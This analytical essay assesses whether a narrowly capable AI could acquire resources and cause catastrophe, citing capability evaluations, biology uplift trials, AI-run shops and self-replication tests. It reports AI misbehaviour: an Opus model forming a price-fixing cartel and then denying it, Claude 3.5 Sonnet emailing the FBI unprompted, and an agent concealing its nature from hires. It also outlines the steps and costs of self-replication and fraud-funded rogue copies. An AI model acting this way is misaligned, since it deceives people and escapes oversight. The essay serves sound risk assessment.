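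One weakness of the comparison with Turing completeness is that ordinary computers passed that threshold decades ago, and programmers have since combined them with planning methods in many ways without getting anything like a human mind. Critics of the threshold view also find it strange to say that models such as GPT-4 have no general intelligence at all. They would expect models to score modestly on a good test of reasoning in new situations and improve over time, rather than jump from nothing to human level. Such a test now exists, and its results appear below.

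The engineer Eric Drexler imagined a future with far less need for general intelligence. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report that Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) discusses, Drexler expects many separate AI services, each far better than people at one task. A translation service would translate superbly and have no other goals. Evolution produced one body that runs, lifts and fights, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines, and each does its job better than a body can. Drexler thinks specialized AI services will likewise do better than a single general intelligence.

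Alexander found this persuasive but had doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, seem to require general intelligence because there are few past cases to learn from. Drexler answers that a system with broad knowledge of the world can still be a service. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, and he expected pressure to build agents because they would be more effective.

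Services that do nothing unless asked would be safer than agents, but many excellent services would also give a resourceful AI much more to find and use. Drexler's examples of a car, a crane and a gun are harmless when nobody is using them, but using them takes very little knowledge of engineering. Drexler also expected the services to help people spot rogue agents and plan how to stop them, so it is not obvious whether people or a rogue AI would gain more.

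Drexler's argument has so far failed on one point, because AI abilities have not stayed in separate systems. In 2019, Alexander illustrated the argument with Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo, two systems that nobody had a reason to combine. The leading systems of 2026 are single models that translate, write programs, search the web and break into computers. Companies sell each model as many different services, but the same model provides the ability behind them all.

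### A test of learning in unfamiliar surroundings

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of small video games. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has a few buttons and can sometimes click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the buttons do and what counts as winning, then use what it learned on the early levels to get through the later ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols and avoided anything too similar to an existing game, so that outside knowledge would be of little use.

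The foundation states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it on first sight, not that a typical person completes all of them.

To score each completed level, the foundation divides the number of moves a good human player took by the number the AI took, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI gets (10/100)², or 1 per cent, for that level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

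In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models, at 0.50 per cent. Because of the squaring, a model would get that score if it solved only the first level of every game, with nearly four times as many moves as the human player. It would also get that score if it matched the human player on the first level of about one game in 13 and solved nothing else. The score is therefore not the share of games won.

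Opus 4.6 did badly partly because of the test's setup. A model needs a wrapper, called a harness, to play the games, and the official one is deliberately plain. The foundation also tried a more elaborate harness that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another game it scored 0.0 per cent with either harness. The foundation concluded that a tailored harness adds human intelligence to the result and that the benefit does not reliably carry over to new games.

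OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the game again after every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older record, its model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on them.

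OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the change it made is ordinary. Anyone would do badly at a puzzle if they forgot all their thoughts after each move. The change also matters for the simple-AI scenario because a better wrapper costs far less than a better model. Someone could make an existing system noticeably more resourceful without making the model more intelligent.

### A test of practical skill

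The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network for an exercise called The Last Ones. The task is a complete attack in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the aim as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, the model has to explore the network, find weaknesses, and use what it gets from one machine to reach the next. It has standard security software and can process up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

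In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, averaged 22 and was the first to finish the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10.

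GPT-5.5's results on the two tests show the sharpest contrast. It sometimes took over an entire simulated network without help, which very few people can do, but it scored 0.4 per cent on the official version of ARC-AGI-3, whose games were chosen because ordinary people can solve them.

But the network was an easy target. No defenders tried to stop the attack, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it is inside them, but that the test can't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

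The two tests also give the model very different surroundings. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately removes nearly everything a resourceful system could use, such as language, software and general knowledge. In the simulated network, the model can find many things of a kind that people have written about at great length. The foundation's explanation fits both results. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current models can automate work in a field if they have learned enough about it and if the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowing the field first.

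If that is right, an AI's resourcefulness will be predictably uneven. Some of the steps in the extinction scenario give clear feedback, such as whether a password works or a payment arrives, so an AI can practise them in training and correct its mistakes. A plan to kill everyone gives no such feedback, because nobody can test it safely and the result would come too late to learn from. An AI could therefore become very good at acquiring resources and still be poor at judging whether its overall plan makes sense.

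### How long a job can an AI finish?

The network attack is a single exercise. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers a broader measure, based on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying experts to do it, and then fits a curve that relates this time to a model's chance of success. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human working time at which the model's estimated chance of success is one half. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model often finishes much sooner than a human expert would.

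Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data, puts the 50 per cent horizon for Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 61 hours, and the 80 per cent horizon at only about 70 minutes. The shorter figure is probably more relevant, because a simple AI that has to complete a long chain of jobs needs reliability more than occasional success on a difficult one. Even by that measure, the same model that made almost no progress on unfamiliar games could usually do a well-defined software job that takes an expert an hour.

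AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80 per cent horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, and in February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for its own set of security tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, warns that some doublings are easier than others. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, he finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, and some of the early growth was easier to achieve than it looked.

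A bigger problem here is that METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and mostly have answers that a program can check. METR says that AI agents do worse on messier work, and getting strangers to cooperate for several months without attracting attention is extremely messy. METR also says that horizons probably differ enormously between fields and that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

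Later evidence points the same way. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's staff to judge. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

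Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. He draws on what OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Between June and October, he says, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Research at an AI company differs from what a simple AI would have to do, but both are full of vague goals and late feedback.

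### Did resourcefulness arrive by a separate route?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the benchmark with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its private reasoning and summarised long records. With that type of harness, it also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

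In a separate experiment, Astra could write and run its own programs while it played. Nobody gave it instructions for one of the games, a maze with guards. It wrote a program to find a path, extended it with rules for combat, added a model of how the patrols moved, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is resourcefulness in a fairly literal sense, because Astra made the tools it lacked.

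ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike the real world. The score also doesn't show how much training on similar games helped Astra. A Gemini model used the right colour code for the foundation's earlier puzzles without being told it, and the foundation suspects that models had been trained on similar puzzles, by accident or design, for both of its earlier tests. For ARC-AGI-3, it made the private games quite different from the public ones to make such training harder.

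On the official harness, OpenAI's successive models scored 0.4 per cent (GPT-5.5), 7.8 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 62.7 per cent (Astra). The middle score is the sort of partial success that critics of the threshold view expected, but the rise was steep enough that someone who believes in a threshold could say Astra crossed it. GPT-5.5's abilities are more telling. If ARC-AGI-3 measures anything close to the ability to form new concepts and plan with them, GPT-5.5 had very little of it and could still take over a simulated network. A system well short of general intelligence can do a good deal of damage, whether or not there is a threshold above it.

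These results may show that practical ability arrived before flexible learning. For some months in 2026, there were AI agents skilled at finding their way through computer networks but nearly helpless in an unfamiliar game. They roughly match the system Armstrong had in mind, with a little general intelligence and a large advantage in one area, and they are also what the simple-AI scenario predicts.

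The other reading is that both abilities came from one general method, and that developers never found a separate, simpler way to make a resourceful machine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pretraining (learning from huge amounts of data), reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model do what people intend). OpenAI claims that this one model leads in computer use, web browsing, software, cybersecurity and science, and that it scores at the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games. The model became much better at these games and also better at attacking computers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, highlights its security results, including a score of 100 per cent on a test called ExploitBench, up from 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

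The two readings are compatible, because "easier to build" can mean "possible earlier" or "possible more cheaply by another route". The evidence partly supports the first meaning. But the order in which abilities arrive is a poor guide to how hard they are to build, because companies have spent far more on programming, which customers pay for, than on puzzle games. GPT-5.5 and Astra were only a few months apart, so the missing ability cannot have been very far off.

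The second meaning has almost no support. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were among the most expensive and broadly trained systems of their time. They may have been simple in that they learned badly in new surroundings, but they knew more about more subjects than any adult does, and it is hard to say how much of their skill at attacking networks depended on that breadth. None of these results comes from a small model, trained only to use tools and search for information, that could finish the network attack but was poor at nearly everything else. Such a model would be a convincing example of a separate route.

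If resourcefulness is a by-product of general training, the scenario is less likely in one respect, because for now only a few companies can create it at the highest level, and each resourceful but simple system soon has a more general successor. Defenders can use that successor, as Drexler hoped. But people can go on running the older system, probably for less money each year, and it will be as good at attacking a weakly defended network as it was before.

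## How much dangerous knowledge can an AI get from the internet?

An AI that can take over a weakly defended network can steal data or shut systems down, but killing people on a large scale would probably also require knowledge of biology, chemistry or engineering. The scenario assumes the AI can look this up online. How much that helps depends on whether the AI has to find a fact, combine facts into a plan, or carry out the plan.

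Cheesemaking is a harmless example. Anyone can look up the right temperature for the milk in seconds. Making a plan takes longer, because the recipe has to suit the milk, equipment and storage the person has. Even with a good plan, a beginner may ruin several batches because they can't tell by touch when the curd is ready to cut.

The internet is best at supplying facts. Search engines gave people facts for decades before language models could use them, and nobody has caused human extinction, so access to facts can't be enough to cause it. A language model has already learned much of what is on the web during training, so live access mostly adds recent or local details, such as what a supplier has in stock.

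The scenario therefore needs an AI that can both make a plan and carry it out. Planning is harder than looking things up because nobody has written a web page for the AI's exact situation. The AI has to fill gaps, choose between sources that disagree, and notice when two pieces of advice don't work together. Carrying out the plan adds no separate obstacle in an attack on a computer, because the work consists of typing commands, which models demonstrated they can do on AISI's simulated network. Physical work, such as the laboratory work behind an engineered pandemic, requires somebody or something to handle the materials.

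### The argument from tacit knowledge

Many people who doubt that AI makes biological weapons much easier to produce base their argument on tacit knowledge. This is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, like a cheesemaker's sense of touch. Experts leave things out of their published methods because they no longer notice doing them, so a reader who follows the text exactly fails and can't tell why. If the missing skill isn't on the internet, an AI can't find it there and can't have learned it from there in training.

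The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how large the obstacle is. Some skills that are hard to describe are easy to show on video, and the internet has plenty of videos. People can also teach themselves a skill by practising until their results improve. Only an experiment can show how often beginners overcome the obstacle, and whether AI helps them.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters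 that normally block dangerous requests. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, with safety training but no technical instruction, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

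The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is not meaningful, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is very wide, ranging from a completion rate about three quarters lower with AI to one 2.6 times as high.

There were some signs that AI helped. On one of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing how few people had completed the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the pooled results of all five. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task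 of this kind 1.42 times as likely, which would raise a success rate of 30 per cent to about 43 per cent. The 95 per cent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI somewhat lowering the success rate and with AI more than doubling it.

The results give the tacit-knowledge argument mixed support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if the missing skills were easier to show than to describe. The researchers had expected the task with the 55.3 per cent success rate to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners who had only the internet taught themselves to do it within eight weeks.

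AI also failed to help with a planning task that had little to do with manual skill. Participants had to work out which materials they needed, and the models often gave them wrong answers that a beginner would struggle to spot. The AI group submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right materials.

### What the trial leaves open

The researchers planned the trial's size around success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. The result makes a huge benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it doesn't show that there was no benefit.

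Those models are also well behind the current ones. In a commentary published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors notes that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. He thinks trials like this one may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. However, participants who used AI more heavily were no more successful at the one task where the researchers could check this.

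The trial was easier than a real attempt in other ways. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Participants did not have to hide what they were doing. The low completion rate under these conditions is somewhat reassuring, although five people did complete the core tasks with only the internet for guidance.

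None of this directly measures what an AI could do on its own. The trial tested a beginner and a model together, and the beginner decided what to ask. An AI agent would ask its own questions, so a beginner's ignorance of what matters would not limit it. But it would lack the beginner's hands and eyes, and the common sense to notice when something on the bench looked wrong. It could hire a person to do the work, but then that person's lack of skill would be a problem again. I don't expect these differences to cancel out, and the trial doesn't show which is larger.

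### Planning and troubleshooting in newer models

Models already scored very well on written tests before the trial began. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, and most still failed. A high score on written questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can help people do laboratory work, and the same is true of later models' higher scores.

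The most detailed newer evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety tests of Claude Mythos 5, a model the company released in June to a few trusted partners. In one exercise, six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than all the specialist teams, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

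This suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise, at least on paper. But non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five by chance alone. Every team used the model, so the graders had to estimate the time saved rather than compare with teams that worked without it. All six biologists also had doctorates, so they are a poor stand-in for a simple AI.

In another exercise, five teams of three used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. They reported that it helped moderately to highly with most stages, but least with the most physical ones, obtaining materials and production. All five plans had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model produced over-complicated designs and optimistic first plans, and missed how errors build up over a long project. It sometimes detected a flaw in a request but continued anyway.

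More facts from the internet would not fix these weaknesses of judgement. Anthropic adds that the model's scientific abilities decline quickly when the user guides it badly. In the simple-AI scenario, no expert is guiding the AI.

### How developers judge the danger

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It meets CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

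Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities, though it says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. Because of how earlier models performed, the company would have needed compelling evidence to classify it lower. It concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, mainly because of its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, but said this decision was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

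Anthropic (2026) reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5, its leading model, in a report of 2 October. It also treats Claude Haiku 5.5, its small and fast model, as meeting CB-1. This suggests that a good deal of dangerous knowledge no longer requires the largest models, which makes the simple-AI scenario more plausible. However, Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 in this area, and found that it struggled with longer, open-ended research.

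OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches this level if it could meaningfully help a novice who has basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first applied the level to a product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice that much.

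A developer treats a model as "CB-1" or "High" when it cannot comfortably rule the ability out, even if nobody has seen a beginner succeed with the model's help. At Anthropic, specialists gather results from automated tests, expert reviewers and small trials, and a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision. The company says it could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs from its tests of Mythos 5 would work.

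There is little outside confirmation of these results. The consulting firm Deloitte supplied some of the reviewers for Mythos 5, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics scored two of the automated tests, but Anthropic chose the tests and interpreted the results. The groups were also small. One chemistry trial compared seven chemists who had the model with three who did not. Outsiders can't easily check the rest, because publishing the model's best answers could be dangerous.

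Independent trials are also slow. METR says the trial by Hong and colleagues took four people more than a year, while a company typically has days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is small for this industry, so such evidence is scarce partly by choice.

### Automated laboratories

Some automated laboratories accept written instructions over the internet and use robots to carry out the experiments, so an AI that can only send text could, in principle, run one. This weakens the tacit-knowledge argument, because engineers have already built much of the manual skill into the robots, and customers don't have to learn that part.

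The benefit is limited to procedures that the laboratory already offers. Staff still have to stock and repair the machines and set up anything unusual, and they can see what a customer has ordered. Robots also don't supply the judgement that Mythos 5 lacked, so they will carry out a flawed plan exactly as written.

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work. Neither their trial nor the published exercises with Mythos 5 tested AI with such tools. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model can reach "Critical", the level above High, by completing the whole process of making a biological threat with connected equipment and no human intervention.

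### Would errors in online material defeat a simple AI?

Much of what people write online is wrong, and writing about dangerous subjects is probably less accurate than most, since people who know the details have good reasons not to publish them. A plan depends on many facts, so a few false ones can ruin it.

Comparing sources helps an AI catch errors, but less than it seems to, because websites copy from each other. Five pages that agree may all repeat one person's mistake. To catch it, the AI has to notice that the claim conflicts with something else it knows, and a simple AI is supposed to be bad at this kind of reasoning.

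Extra information can make a model perform worse. In one test of Mythos 5, models had to predict a biological property, and some versions of the test included public data about a similar but different case. Several earlier Claude models did worse with these data than when they relied on reasoning alone. Mythos 5 did not do worse, which Anthropic interprets as better scientific judgement. Models may therefore be getting better at handling misleading material, but this improvement came with a more capable model, so it is not much help to a simple one.

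An AI doesn't have to spot every error in advance if it can try the plan, see it fail and correct it. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is about 90 per cent. Those attempts would take 22 minutes at a minute each, as they might on a computer, but nearly two years at a month each, with the AI having to pay for materials every time.

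Failures that other people can see are a bigger problem. If each failed attempt has a 20 per cent chance of alerting someone who stops the project, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 36 per cent, however many times the AI is willing to try. These figures are invented, and they assume that the plan can work at all. If the plan relies on a false claim, repeating it won't help unless the AI finds out which claim is false.

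A failed laboratory experiment often doesn't show what went wrong. The participants in the 2025 trial had free materials, unlimited attempts and no need for secrecy, and for one task they could get test results within a day. Even so, only nine of the 153 completed the core tasks. An AI might diagnose its failures better than the participants did, but reviewers found that even Mythos 5 recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes.

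## Can it obtain money, computers and human help?

To carry out a harmful plan, an AI needs money, a computer to run on, and people to do what it can't do online. A human criminal usually starts with a bank account, a laptop and a few acquaintances, but a rogue AI starts with none of these unless somebody provides them.

### Earning money

Most of the evidence about whether AI can obtain money comes from having it run small shops. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, began with a simulation called Vending-Bench. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, an article on a French technology site, the company wanted to find out whether AI systems can acquire resources on their own. At the launch in late 2024, every model failed. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime and declared its business metaphysically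 impossible. By May 2025, Claude Opus 4 had beaten the human baseline.

*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. The model searches the internet for suppliers, orders goods by email, fills the machine and sets the prices. It pays $2 a day for the location and goes out of business if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 had $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.6 had $8,018.

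The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, and they get good prices by haggling or finding another supplier. That is close to what resourcefulness means here, and models have improved at it quickly. But the customers are simulated. Their purchases depend on things like price, season and weather, and they never try to talk the model into a discount.

In 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude called Claudius run a shop with real customers in its office lunchroom. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual items but made so many mistakes that Anthropic said it would not hire it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models ran the shop and it rarely had a week with a loss. Much of the improvement came from better tools and from instructions to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Claudius remained easy to fool.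 It was ready to sign a type of onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids, and it offered an employee a job as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. It also had no way to pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

Since April 2026, an AI agent called Luna has run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, with a credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000. Etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs had paid Anthropic to use its model.

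The true loss is probably larger than the budget suggests. Luna has spent about $60,000 (the $40,000 missing from the budget plus the $20,000 of revenue). The rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), or $37,500 over five months. The remaining $22,500 would hardly cover five months of stock and two full-time wages in San Francisco, even before the cost of running the AI. Andon Labs presumably pays some of these costs separately.

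A new shop assistant would avoid many of Luna's mistakes. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and it failed to schedule anyone to work on opening day. Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove (Willison, 2026). When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. By mid-May the café had spent most of its budget of more than $21,000 and sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*.

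However, a shop with rent and wages is a hard way to make money, and Andon's founders did not expect this one to be lucrative. A rogue AI could choose fraud or online work, which has lower costs. It might also do better at business than Luna by being less kind. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's bad deals came from its training to be helpful, and etailment reports that more ruthless models made more profit in Andon's tests. In a version of the simulation in which models competed, Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices, sent its rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied having done so, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

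Mona's mistake with the eggs came from a poor understanding of its own kitchen, which ruthlessness would not have fixed. A simple AI will, by definition, make more mistakes of this kind. It could probably earn or steal modest sums online, where the work is repetitive and feedback is quick, but there is much less reason to think it could use the money to run a large project.

### Getting computers

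Luna runs on Anthropic's computers, and Andon Labs pays for the use. If the payments stopped or Anthropic closed the account, Luna would stop too. An AI can escape this dependence only by self-replication, which means copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running without human help. In general terms, it needs five things:

1. a copy of its own weights, as the model's learned numbers are called
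2. a computer with enough memory to run them
3. money to rent that computer, or unauthorised access to it
4. a working installation of the weights and the wrapper
5. a way to keep all this going when software fails, a bill comes due or a provider closes the account.

AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests these abilities by having models attempt the component tasks of self-replication in a controlled environment. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. It could rent computers from cloud companies and copy model weights out of a weakly protected system. The models had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

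AISI later reported that success on such component tasks had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It cautioned that success on simplified tasks does not mean a model could replicate under real conditions. One reason is that the model would have to succeed at every stage. If it has a 60 per cent chance of passing each of five stages and gets only one attempt at each, its chance of completing all five is about 8 per cent. Retries would raise that figure, but a failed identity check may draw attention.

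The weights are the hardest thing on the list for a model like Claude to obtain, because Anthropic keeps them on protected servers that an agent doesn't normally have access to. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A simple AI that spreads by itself is therefore most likely to be an open-weight model, so it matters how capable these models are.

Open models are not far behind the leading closed ones on Vending-Bench 2. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, finished with an average of $8,164, level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. By that measure, open models in late September were at most about seven and a half months behind. Andon Labs estimates that Chinese models lag Western ones by about 111 days on this test, but that comparison is by country and includes closed models. A vending simulation is weak evidence about other skills, but if the same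 lag held for computer security, somebody could already download a model that completes about half of AISI's simulated network attack, as Opus 4.6 did.

The hardware is expensive for a private person but cheap for a company. The largest open models have around a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. That is far more than an ordinary computer's graphics card can hold, but it fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte data-centre chips. Renting such a server costs about $140,000 a year, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. Andon Market's entire revenue would cover about a third of that.

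But a server can run many copies of a model at once, because they share the same weights. If it runs 50, each costs about $2,800 a year. GLM-5.3's simulated profit of about $7,700 would cover that if every copy could find a business as profitable as the vending machine in the test. Much smaller models, with about 30 billion weights, fit on a good gaming graphics card. They would be far easier to hide and replace, but they are much less capable.

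METR has examined how large a population of rogue copies could grow. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that rogue agents could earn significant sums from existing kinds of fraud and obtain many chips through irregular channels. In METR's example, getting 5 per cent of the money that criminals take from businesses through email fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

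At the rent assumed above, $200 million a year would pay for about 1,400 servers, enough to run about 70,000 copies at 50 per server. To reach that number, the agents would have to compete successfully with experienced human fraudsters who would not want new rivals, spend nearly all their income on computers, find enough chips for sale or rent, and keep the authorities from closing most of their accounts. The number of copies a server can run also varies greatly with the model and the work. METR gave a dedicated test for this threat a lower priority and chose to measure more basic abilities, such as adaptability.

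*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* gives similar numbers. In this fictional scenario, rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open model, and number about 100,000 by November. 70 per cent of them aim to make money, and only 3 per cent have destructive goals. These proportions are guesses, but most people who release such agents would probably want an income from them, and an AI whose goal is income would have little reason to cause human extinction because it needs customers.

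### Getting people to help

Luna has shown that an AI can recruit staff. It advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 short video interviews with its camera off. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna did not tell the first two people it hired that an AI would be their only boss. One of them asked whether he would speak to a human at any point in the process. Luna said no, and he took the job anyway. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that when another applicant said he couldn't see Luna's face, Luna told him it was an AI and had no face.

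So an AI may not need to deceive anyone about what it is. But Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the wages, and its staff signed the lease and helped with the permits. That gives job applicants good reason to trust the arrangement. Without such backing, a rogue AI would have to offer short freelance jobs, where clients and workers often never meet, or do business in somebody else's name.

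The workers also use their own judgment. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a clerk at Andon Market says it is "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. Mona's baristas likewise knew what would happen to an egg in a high-speed oven and said so.

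Relying on human workers is a serious difficulty for the scenario, because a simple AI needs their common sense to correct its plan when it is wrong, and they can do that only if they know something about the plan's purpose. Workers who know that can also go to the police. If the AI tells them nothing, it has to get every detail right itself. A more intelligent AI could divide the project into harmless-looking pieces that fit together without anyone's help.

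The AI would also have to manage people for months. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that the store manager, Luna, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgot about it, and acted only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory. An AI that forgets its own rules would be bad at leading a conspiracy, though better note-keeping may fix this fairly soon.

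AI is stronger at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An AI can hold thousands of such conversations at once, at very little cost, and only a few need to succeed. General intelligence may not matter much for persuasion either, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human argument.

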